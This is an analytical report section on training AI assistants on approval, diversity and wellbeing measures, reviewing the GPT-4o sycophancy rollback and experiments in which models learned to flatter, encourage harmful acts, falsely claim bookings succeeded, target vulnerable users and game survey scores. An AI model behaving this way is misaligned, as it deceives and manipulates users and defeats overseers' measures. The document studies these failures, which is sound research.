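Suppose the assistant has learned five good answers to a question, one for each of five numbered roles. Five samples, one per role, are always different, so the model looks fully diverse. But if the company assigns each user a role at random, two users get the same answer with probability 1/5. Suppose also that without the assistant, people would have chosen among 200 equally likely answers, so two people would have matched with probability 1/200. Among a million people, each answer would then have had about 5,000 adherents, compared with about 200,000 for each of the assistant's five.

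If the model gave everyone the same answer before training, the training helped by lowering the probability of a match from 1 to 1/5. But the reward doesn't depend on what people would have written by themselves, so it doesn't reflect that matches are still 40 times as common as they would have been without the model.

The same problem arises without roles, when the model draws each response independently. Suppose that different answers are a distance of 1 apart and identical ones a distance of 0. With m equally likely answers, the expected average distance between responses is then

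1 − 1/m

The diversity score is 0 for one answer, 0.8 for five and 0.995 for 200, so going from five answers to 200 adds less than 0.2. If raters slightly prefer the five most popular answers, the quality reward can easily outweigh that gain.

Small groups also make the remaining difference hard to see. Eight responses drawn from 200 equally likely answers contain no repeats 87 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for eight drawn from 50, so many groups receive the maximum bonus in either case. Averaging over thousands of prompts during training can still reveal the difference, but the incentive to go from 50 answers to 200 is weak.

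The city experiment shows how much a count of different answers can exaggerate variety. If users received cities in the proportions that Chen and colleagues found, two users would get the same city 94 percent of the time after ordinary training, 38 percent with the average-distance bonus and 29 percent with the determinant. The model trained with the determinant named 11 cities, but 45 percent of its answers were Budapest, and its variety was equivalent to about 3.4 equally popular cities.

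*Forty Shades of Blue* takes its title from a similar count. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model. With 40 shades in 100 responses, the chance that two users get the same shade could be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent, depending on how often each shade came up.

Matches can become more common well before everybody uses an assistant. Suppose a share p of people take one of its five answers, and that these are among the 200 that people already gave. Two people chosen at random then match with probability

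p²/5 + (1 − p²)/200

When a quarter of people use the assistant, this is 1.7 percent, more than three times the original rate.

These rewards also compare responses only within a single prompt. An assistant could earn a high diversity score on every prompt by offering the same five very different essay plans for every topic, while essays on different topics became more alike. The trained model in *Forty Shades of Blue* gives a small hint of how this might happen. Asked six times for a well-received book, it named six different ones, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

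Without a role instruction, the model returns to its standard behaviour, so users would get the added variety only if the company assigned them roles. If the company instead showed everyone all six answers, people could choose for themselves, but everyone's list might be much the same.

People did not write anything with the trained models in any of these three experiments. Some users might treat an unusual suggestion as a starting point, while others might reject it and ask again until they get a familiar one. Researchers could test how people respond by adding a group that uses a diversity-trained model to a randomized writing experiment like Doshi and Hauser's.

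## Training on approval and wellbeing scores

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies train assistants on how people are doing days or weeks after a conversation. They write that existing alignment work does not make long-term wellbeing a training target. When OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, it did not describe any model trained that way. The evidence in this section therefore comes from scores that are easier to collect: thumbs-up ratings, simulated users' ratings and simulated audiences' choices. Like wellbeing survey answers, these scores come from someone the assistant can influence, whether a person or a model playing one.

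### The GPT-4o update

The update that made GPT‑4o sycophantic combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made this worse.

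A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can be enough to make training encourage flattery. Suppose a flattering reply scores −1 on the main signal and +3 on users' ratings. If ratings have 10 percent of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the reply scores −0.6 overall and training discourages flattery. If ratings have 30 percent, it scores +0.2 and training encourages flattery.

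Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone. But they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. Despite the testers' concerns, the company launched the model because users had responded well.

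The A/B test was a weak check on this update. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both the test and the training reward.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI says it missed this because its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show it in enough detail. The full launch may also have helped expose the problem, because people enjoy praise less once they learn that everyone else gets it too.

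In this episode, a company trained a model on approval, tested it for approval, and withdrew it three days after release. Because so much changed at once, the episode does not show how much harm the thumbs ratings did by themselves.

### High ratings for potentially harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, has since looked at what users' ratings reward. It calls a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Transcripts rarely reveal somebody's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. That potential exists when, for example, an assistant confirms a user's belief that colleagues are spying on them, declares a partner "toxic",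 or writes romantic messages that the user sends word for word.

To find out how common this is, Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Of these, 0.076 percent had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

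The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subjects.

Ratings were also above average when the transcript showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when a user had acted against their own values or made a judgment that didn't reflect them. These low ratings partly result from how the classifier identified such cases. It looked for signs such as expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice seldom rate it highly. Still, the contrast suggests that thumbs ratings can discourage harms that users notice and reward those they don't.

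These are correlations, and people who want their beliefs confirmed may rate everything generously. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People also choose whether to leave a rating. But Sharma and colleagues point out that if users found this behaviour both obvious and unpleasant, the ratings should show it.

Even a small user preference for potentially disempowering interactions is enough to make a release test misleading. Suppose 80 percent of ordinary interactions and 85 percent of potentially disempowering ones get a thumbs-up. If a new version doubles the share of potentially disempowering interactions from 5 to 10 percent, its overall approval rises by 0.25 percentage points, which would look like a slight improvement in an A/B test.

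Removing raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training may not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues used artificial prompts to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for disempowerment.

In the rated interactions, potential disempowerment became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Here too, the evidence comes from one society and a few releases. Sharma and colleagues say the rise could also reflect changes in who leaves feedback or in how much people confide in Claude, and they don't attribute it to any one cause.

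### Training on simulated users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards approval and little else. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from the users' point of view on a scale from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations stood in for thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth for thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

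They tried this in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something the user badly wants to do, such as drink or steal | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip or table | No mention that the booking tool has failed | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the plan |
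| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying cigarettes | A user who takes the step and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward these replies, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward them. It does show that the model's earlier safety training did not keep it from finding such replies. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, behaved similarly.

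The most important result for aggregate measures came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If each of these users lost one point of life satisfaction, the population average would fall by only 0.02 points, the same effect as in this report's worked example. Even if an experiment were large enough to detect the fall, researchers could not tell from the average that it was concentrated in 2 percent of users.

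Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour either. A model trained with 2 percent of such users scored the same on them as the original. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75 percent of the total.

A second defence, which used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training, worked better and often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When a filter misses subtle manipulation, that manipulation becomes the best remaining way to get a high rating.

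Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason in private before answering. It almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers, but the result means that a developer can't take a model's stated concern for people's wellbeing as evidence that training on wellbeing has worked.

### Training to win an audience

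The simulated users in the 2024 experiment were designed to reward harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether dishonesty also appears when the audience only picks the message it prefers. They had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. Twenty simulated people, each with their own biography, compared two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the one the majority preferred. In the version shown here, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

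The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version and what share of messages another model flagged as misrepresenting the product or containing disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
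| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, but some of the increases are tiny. Each task had 1,024 test messages, and Llama's increase on the sales task was about three messages, less than the flagging model's results varied between runs. Qwen's increase on the social media task, from about 17 messages to 49, is much more convincing. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

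Dishonesty looks more like a side effect of learning to appeal to people than the main way the models won. On social media, Qwen won 7.5 percentage points more often than chance, but the share of misleading posts rose by only 3.1 points. Even if each additional misleading post had turned a certain loss into a win, those posts would explain less than half of the improvement.

How honest a model remains depends partly on who judges it. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts, such as age and income, instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections rose again. On average, though, disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

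Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they didn't buy the products, so they had no chance to be disappointed later. Buyers asked for a rating after delivery might have marked the model down for inventing the silicone. This is essentially the argument for training on long-run outcomes.

### The case for training on wellbeing

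Anderson and colleagues observe that people now ask assistants for help with relationships, moral questions and long-term goals, where the answer they want to hear often isn't the one that would help them most. People trust good mentors and therapists because they are willing to say unwelcome things, but training an assistant on immediate approval doesn't reward it for doing so. The paper gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the situation. Ratings of individual replies would not reflect that harm.

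They propose that companies offer at least one widely available, optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. Days or weeks later, the company would ask willing users about outcomes such as regret or progress towards their goals. It would use the answers only for evaluation at first, and train on them only where they had proved valid.

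The proposal includes three kinds of training signal, listed here from least to most resource-intensive. The first scores single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. The second uses value models, which predict a conversation's outcome while it is still going on, so that training can reward each reply for how much it raises the prediction. The third compares whole conversations by their outcomes.

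This last method has a useful mathematical property. Write V₀ for the prediction at the start and Vₜ for the prediction after reply t. The reward for reply t is

Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

and a final step adds the difference between the person's actual follow-up answer and the last prediction. The intermediate predictions cancel, so the total is always the actual answer minus V₀. The table shows a conversation with a warm reply followed by an awkward question, scored by an accurate value model and by one that overrates warmth.

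| Step | Accurate prediction | Reward | Prediction that overrates warmth | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | | 6.0 | |
| Warm reply | 6.4 | +0.4 | 7.4 | +1.4 |
| Awkward question | 6.1 | −0.3 | 6.1 | −1.3 |
| Actual follow-up answer | 6.5 | +0.4 | 6.5 | +0.4 |
| Total | | +0.5 | | +0.5 |

The errors cancel only if the person answers the follow-up survey. Most people won't do so for most of their conversations, so a company would be tempted to treat the last prediction as the outcome. With the second value model, a conversation that stopped after the warm reply would then earn 1.4, while one that went on to the awkward question would earn 0.1. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps assign credit but does not specify the right goal.

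A value model can also learn the wrong thing from past conversations, for the same reason a surrogate can. People who talk about their divorce are probably less happy on average than people who talk about their holidays. A value model trained on such data would raise its prediction whenever a conversation moved from divorce to holidays, and the assistant would learn to change the subject.

Whether any of this is practical depends largely on the outcome measured. Regret about a specific decision might shift by 0.2 standard deviations, which would take about 400 follow-up answers per group to detect. Detecting the worked example's effect on life satisfaction would take about 100,000 per group. Anderson and colleagues mostly emphasise narrower outcomes, like regret about a specific decision.

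### Objections and the Goodhart problem

Anderson and colleagues reply to four objections, but not to the Goodhart objection that follow-up answers will stop tracking wellbeing once an assistant learns to raise them. They do warn that training on dense proxies such as engagement invites reward hacking. Their four replies can still be tested against the Goodhart objection.

Some people think that training on immediate preferences is the right default because a wellbeing assistant would feel intrusive and moralizing. Anderson and colleagues answer that the default can stay and that only people who want a wellbeing mode would use it. Making the mode optional limits how many people a bad measure could harm, but it doesn't improve the measure. It could also concentrate the harm, since people who choose the mode may be unusually ready to take its advice.

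Others object that long-term outcomes are too noisy to measure and that collecting data on them threatens privacy. Supporters reply that companies already optimize proxies such as engagement, which nobody audits for long-run effects, and that a little voluntary follow-up would be an improvement. This reply is convincing for evaluation but weaker for training, because a proxy that tracks the goal more closely in ordinary data can still fail under strong optimization.

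They reply to the charge of paternalism that users would choose the role, see brief reasons when the assistant disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Users can overrule pushback they can see, but this would not have helped those in Williams and colleagues' experiment who received encouragement they wanted.

The last objection is that companies should leave training alone and fix these problems through product design. Anderson and colleagues answer that design features will keep conflicting with a model trained for short-term approval and may become less effective over time. This is a good argument, but it also applies to their own proposal. They want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, and training a model to raise follow-up answers would push it toward getting around those limits, much as the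 booking model got around its filter.

The proposal's best protection is that training comes only after evaluation and validation. But validation shows that answers tracked wellbeing before training, and training can break that link. A company would have to validate the measure again after each round of training, against something not used in the training. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating the same wellbeing evaluations after major updates, but if those evaluations use the same questions as the reward, they would have the same weakness as the A/B test on GPT‑4o.

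### National happiness as a target

Economists had a similar debate about governments. As happiness research improved, some people wanted governments to maximize average happiness. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, argued against pursuing this through direct policy. In *The use of happiness research for public policy* (2012), they objected that researchers tended to imagine a benevolent dictator, and drew on public choice theory, which treats politicians as people with their own interests. They wanted happiness research to help societies choose better institutions.

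Frey and Gallus (2013) argue in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* that once a government makes a national happiness index its goal, the index can no longer be trusted, because citizens have a reason to answer strategically and the government has a reason to manipulate it. Their argument about incentives doesn't show how large the distortion would be.

The argument about governments also applies to AI companies. A company that sells a wellbeing mode benefits from a high score, and it decides when to send the survey, how to word it and whom to ask, so it could raise the score without changing the assistant.

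Strategic answers may be less of a problem, because one person's answer barely moves a national average and would barely affect the training of an assistant with millions of users. The incentive to misreport is stronger if the assistant adapts to each person's answers. Someone tired of being challenged could then report feeling worse to make the assistant stop. But in Anderson and colleagues' design, that person could switch to another role, so they would have little reason to lie.

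An assistant could influence people's survey answers by talking with them privately in the weeks before the survey. Frey and his coauthors did not have to consider this possibility, because a government can't hold a private conversation with every citizen.

### How an assistant could raise the score

The most obvious way for an assistant to raise its wellbeing scores is to influence how people answer the survey. It could end each conversation by telling people how far they have come, so that they remember this when the survey arrives. A company can make this harder by sending the survey at a random time and outside the app. But someone who has heard for months that they are making progress may believe it whenever and wherever they are asked.

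Asking about regret does not solve this. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on false beliefs confirmed by Claude still held those beliefs and did not regret what they had done. Training a model to reduce regret would therefore not discourage such conversations, and might even teach it to defend bad decisions afterwards. To detect this, a company would need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's view, such as whether a belief is true or a debt has been paid.

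Training could also change who answers the survey. Suppose half the people in a coaching mode would rate their lives at 8 and half at 5, for an average of 6.5. If the coach is curt with people who are struggling, and half of the lower-scoring group leaves before the survey, the average rises to 7 although nobody is better off. This increase is 25 times the effect in the worked example. Users' freedom to leave protects them from a bad coach, but it also makes it easier for the average to rise in this way. The company could reduce the problem by surveying everyone who ever started the mode, but people who have left are the hardest to reach.

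The hardest effect to judge is an assistant lowering people's expectations. Someone who rates their life at 6 because they want a better job might rate it at 7 after learning to want less. This can help, and therapists sometimes help people accept what they can't change. But it can also keep someone in a bad job or marriage, and the score rises either way. Asking about progress towards goals has a similar weakness, because an assistant can encourage people to choose easier goals. To judge whether the change was good, someone would have to look at what people gave up, and perhaps ask them whether they endorse it.

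An assistant's advice can also raise a user's score while harming someone else. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude called partners abusive or narcissistic and told users to leave them. Some users may have been better off for leaving, but if the description was unfair, a survey of users would not capture the partner's loss. Anderson and colleagues suggest adding constraints on harm to other people, which would require measuring that harm.

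It is uncertain whether current training methods could find these strategies when the reward arrives weeks later. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with training over one or two steps, which they attributed to unstable training. A method that can't learn to game a delayed survey probably can't learn to improve people's lives from it either. A value model that rewards every reply would make it easier to learn both.

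A company could start to find out with a randomized trial among people who choose the coaching mode. Half would get a coach trained on follow-up answers, and the other half would get an ordinary model instructed to act as a coach. This comparison would also test the claim that product design is enough. The company would judge both by an outcome it had not used in training. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 400 answers per group, which would take about 1,400 people per group if 28 percent responded, as in Anthropic's second survey.

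## Simulated populations, audits and written principles

A developer that can't wait for real outcomes could simulate them. It could also use society-wide measures only to check finished versions of its assistant, rather than in training, or include concern for society-wide effects in the written principles that guide the assistant's behavior. Each approach avoids some of the problems of training on an aggregate measure, but the developer still needs data from real societies to know whether any of them works.

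### A mathematical model of lock-in

Qiu and colleagues analysed ChatGPT conversations and also built a mathematical model of how a population and its assistant could settle on a false belief and stay there, which they call lock-in. In the model, N − 1 people and one assistant all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each takes a new measurement with some random error. The assistant combines its own estimate with the people's, and each person combines theirs with the assistant's. The assistant multiplies each person's stated confidence by a factor λ₁, and people multiply the assistant's by λ₂. A factor of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it.

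Lock-in happens because people count the same evidence twice. Someone's estimate feeds into the assistant's, comes back as advice, and looks to that person like independent confirmation. One such round trip multiplies the confidence they started with by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, early beliefs lose their influence and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to time. At 1.1, a hundred round trips multiply the weight of an early belief by nearly 14,000, so new evidence has almost no effect. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times at each of several values. At 0.9 the estimates approached the truth, and at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong number.

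The threshold looks easy to cross. With 100 people, it is crossed if both factors exceed 0.1. Lock-in can still happen when everyone has a personal assistant, though with one person and one assistant, the product of the two factors has to exceed 1.

However, the theorem implies only that the final estimate will differ from the truth, and the difference can be small. For 100 people and a value of 1.1, the model's equations imply a permanent error of about 2 percent of the typical error in one measurement, because the final belief still averages many people's early measurements. If the people and the assistant trust each other fully, the permanent error is between about 10 and 33 percent. These figures assume that people's errors are independent and that nobody starts with an opinion. A mistake that most people shared at the start would not average out.

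It is also unclear which side of the threshold a real assistant is on. Knowing that it has 800 million users isn't enough to tell, because people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues note. If the assistant gives all its users together the same weight as its own evidence, then (N − 1) × λ₁ is 1 and the size of the population has no effect. Lock-in then requires people to trust the assistant more than themselves. Fact-checking and knowledge that the assistant doesn't get from its users can also pull people away from a false belief. The model represents outside evidence only as new measurements of constant accuracy, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how these influences interact with the feedback loop.

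### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with views on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that everyone consulted. The authority had no knowledge beyond what any copy of the model has, and it based its opinion on the group's. After each consultation, the simulated people updated their views, and a larger model placed every view on a scale from 0 to 1.

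Opinions on all four questions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The group was initially split into two camps over whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that opinions consistently converged on extreme views across eight runs with different questions and starting opinions.

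The published instructions make this result less surprising. They described the authority to the simulated people as an expert, assigned them a level of trust in it, and limited each opinion to fewer than ten words. They also required an unambiguous stance and did not allow calling the question complex, which makes it hard for a group to settle in the middle. The authority had to choose its opinion from those already in the group, so it had little room to introduce new ones.

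The simulation therefore shows that lock-in can happen when people defer to an authority that repeats their own opinions, but not how much real users defer. A natural control would be an authority that never sees the group's opinions. If the simulated people still converged, it would be because they trusted a single adviser or because of the model's own leanings, not because of the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues also want future simulations to present people with new evidence, since a belief is locked in only if people keep it despite good reasons to change their minds.

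### What more simulated societies can add

Simulation solves the problem of having only one society to study. A researcher can simulate the same society 1,000 times with a new version of an assistant and 1,000 times without it, keeping everything else the same, including the starting conditions. Elections and recessions happen only if the researcher adds them, and simulating five years may take an afternoon.

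But the simulator's mistakes affect every run, just as a recession affects every survey respondent. Suppose the results of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points of life satisfaction, and the simulator's estimate of people's average reaction is systematically off by 0.05 points. Averaging 10,000 runs reduces the random error to 0.005 points but leaves the 0.05-point error, which is more than twice the 0.02-point effect in the worked example. Using simulators built on different language models would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

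Mitchell and colleagues list several weaknesses of simulated users. Most simulations cover only a few conversations, and over longer periods they drift into unrealistic situations. A language model also has difficulty keeping a character consistent while letting the character's life change naturally. When researchers describe characters by age, sex or nationality, the model may produce stereotypes. And a simulation can't reveal kinds of harm missing from the model's training data.

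Stereotyped characters are a particular problem for measuring diversity, because they make the simulated population too uniform even before anyone uses an assistant. Suppose real people would choose among 200 equally likely answers to a question, but simulated people would choose among only 20. If an assistant then gives each person one of five equally likely answers, two real people become 40 times as likely to give the same answer, while two simulated people become only four times as likely. A researcher relying on the simulation would greatly underestimate the loss of variety.

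Researchers can check some of a simulator's predictions against real people. For instance, real people preferred El and Zou's trained sales pitches in 56 percent of comparisons, about as often as simulated customers did. A tougher check would be to predict the results of trials like the one in which people gave up AI for two weeks. The results would have to be unpublished, since a language model may remember published ones. But choosing between two sales pitches takes a minute, and even a two-week trial provides little evidence about how a society changes over five years. Researchers need real societies to check five-year predictions, and they have few of them.

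Simulations may be more useful for testing methods than for predicting outcomes. Before measuring real writing, a researcher could simulate societies in which an assistant has no effect and count how often the planned analysis finds one anyway. Liu and Shu did something similar when they reproduced most of an apparent effect by varying only the length of Reddit comments. Such a test doesn't require simulated people to behave exactly like real ones.

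If a company trains an assistant on simulated outcomes, the simulator becomes the proxy, and only computing power limits how hard the company can optimize for it. Suppose the company rewarded an assistant for keeping opinions varied in Qiu and colleagues' simulation. Opinions converged there because the simulated people trusted the authority, so the assistant could easily earn the reward by giving advice so confusing that everyone ignored it. The company could also reward helpful advice, but simulated people would have to judge what is helpful, and Williams and colleagues' experiments showed how readily a model learns to exploit such judgments.

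### Audits kept apart from training

A company could instead leave aggregate measures out of training and use them only in audits. Every year or so, it would compare users' wellbeing or the variety of their writing with earlier results. Training would then never directly reward the assistant for tricks that raise the measure. If the measure tracked people's wellbeing reasonably well before, it would have a better chance of continuing to do so.

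Keeping a measure out of training doesn't fully protect it, because training on something else can also distort it. For example, an assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings may learn to end conversations cheerfully, which also raises users' survey answers.

An audit can reliably detect only large changes. Suppose a company compares life satisfaction under two versions, with the common shocks of 0.05 points from the earlier example, and sets its alarm to have a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The alarm would detect a fall of 0.2 points about 88 percent of the time, but a fall of 0.1 points only 41 percent of the time and a fall of 0.02 points only 9 percent. The audit would be a reasonable safeguard against a disaster but would miss most small losses.

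When a company acts on an audit, it creates some of the pressure it was trying to avoid. If half of all candidate versions fail a gate and the company releases six versions a year, the selection could reach a total of 10 nats in about two and a half years, as much as a typical reinforcement learning run. Staff will also notice what passes and design for it. An auditor can slow this down by revealing less. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts contain at most ten bits, enough to pick one design out of 1,024, while ten scores reported to three digits could contain ten times as much.

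The auditor could also keep the survey questions secret and change them regularly. But changing the questions makes the results harder to compare over time, as happened with the Census Bureau's figures on AI use.

Deciding what to audit is difficult too. A student may use the same model through a chat app, a school's tutoring program and a word processor, each with its own instructions and filters. Neumann and Singh point out that each organisation typically sees only the parts it manages, and that auditing the model alone misses what the parts do together. Auditing the finished product shows what happens to users but not why. An audit of diversity would also need to compare products from different companies, because the answers from each assistant can be varied even when both assistants give the same set.

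An audit protects people only if the company acts on it. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic GPT‑4o update despite its testers' doubts. A company can make this less likely by deciding in advance which result would delay a release and letting an outsider check that it keeps to the decision.

### The case for optimizing long-run measures

Mitchell and colleagues want to go further than audits. They argue that current training is based only on people's immediate preferences and doesn't account for how those preferences may deteriorate over time. They call on language researchers to develop measures of long-term change and build "evaluation targets that can be optimized against." Developers could use the measures as limits that an assistant must stay within, or as a reward. For example, a program could estimate from people's messages whether they are losing skills, and training could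 discourage the assistant's behaviour that leads to this.

The best argument for training assistants on long-run measures is that developers will optimize for something in any case. If these measures are used only in audits, thumbs-up ratings and similar signals will keep shaping the assistant between audits. Even an imperfect estimate of the skills users lose might be a better guide than their approval.

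But Mitchell and colleagues' warnings about these measures are also reasons not to train hard on them. They say that, without proper validation, a program that estimates someone's psychological state from text may be only a weak approximation that works in some contexts, and that people may have a problem without mentioning it. Suppose training rewards an assistant when users show fewer signs of loneliness in their messages. The assistant could make people less lonely, or it could respond so briskly to any mention of loneliness that they stop bringing it up. The program would give both the same score. The paper discusses validity at some length, but not how training on a measure would change what it means.

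Of the proposed uses, limits are safer than rewards. A rule that the assistant must respond differently when someone shows signs of a crisis affects few conversations, and once the assistant complies, it gains nothing by improving the score further. A reward pushes the assistant to improve its score in every conversation, however good the score already is.

A developer could also train on one measure and audit with another. For example, it might train on estimates of dependence from conversations, and separately ask people how many hours they spend with friends. If estimated dependence kept falling while people spent less time with friends, the developer would have a reason to stop training on the estimates. This works only if the audit measure is precise enough to show a decline in time to act, so the developer should choose a narrow outcome that changes quickly.

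### Replies as policies

The remaining option is to put the concern into written principles. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a long document describing the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. The company uses the document in training and says it directly shapes what Claude does, though Claude's replies might not always live up to it.

The constitution says that because many people send Claude similar messages, its decisions about how to reply are "more like policies than individual choices." Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message. If they ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are curious or want to stay safe, and the answer is easy to find elsewhere, so Claude should probably give it. For some requests, Claude should refuse even if only one person in a million would use the answer to harm others.

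This exercise appears in guidance on misuse. The passage that comes closest to discussing diversity is in the section on honesty. It says that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also says Claude should help people reason well and favour approaches that don't lead to excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views." Another passage warns that Claude can repeat its errors across conversations.

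To use the 1,000-user exercise for diversity, Claude has to look for the best set of 1,000 replies rather than the single reply that does best on average. Looking for a single reply works for misuse because the harms from separate replies mostly add up, but with diversity the value of each reply depends on the other 999. If Claude looks for the best single essay outline for 1,000 students, it will give all of them the same one.

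In the earlier example, raters preferred outline A to outline B by 55 to 45. Giving each outline to half the students would add variety, but half of them would get the slightly less popular one. Claude could avoid this trade-off by asking students what they want to argue and building the outline around their answers, so that the variety comes from the students. Some students would find the question annoying, and a rater might prefer an assistant that produced an outline without asking.

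Claude also has to follow this policy without seeing what it has told anyone else. Chen and colleagues found that language models are poor at spreading their choices evenly without help, and that one kept recommending Tokyo. An assistant that tried to vary its outlines might still give nearly everyone the same one. The company could help by supplying a random number with each request, or by training the model on groups of replies.

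### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI's similar document, the Model Spec, assigns responsibility for society differently. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It reasons that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be in the position of judging morality very broadly.

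Under this approach, people at OpenAI address society-wide effects mostly through the rules and defaults they write. The Model Spec includes defaults on objectivity and avoiding sycophancy, and a commitment not to optimize replies for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. Outsiders can read these rules and object to them, but the model has less reason to address an effect that no rule mentions. Anthropic's approach gives Claude more room to notice such an effect, but makes it harder for outsiders to predict what Claude will do about it.

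Some benefits of written rules may conflict with diversity. OpenAI says specific guidance reduces variation across similar prompts and makes behaviour easier to understand. Less variation is desirable when people ask what a medicine does or whether the assistant will help with a task, since they should be treated alike, but it is less desirable when a million students ask for an essay topic. A developer could ask for consistency in facts and in what the assistant is willing to do, but variety in the ideas it suggests.

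### Testing whether a principle works

An assistant can apply a written principle without outcome data, so the company can include it in the next version instead of waiting years for results. The principle also provides no score that an assistant could learn to raise.

However, training may reintroduce a score. If a developer has another model grade how well each reply follows the principle, those grades are per-conversation signals. An assistant asked to protect independent thinking could learn to end every reply with a reminder that other views exist while still giving every student the same outline, and a grader that saw one reply at a time could not detect the repetition.

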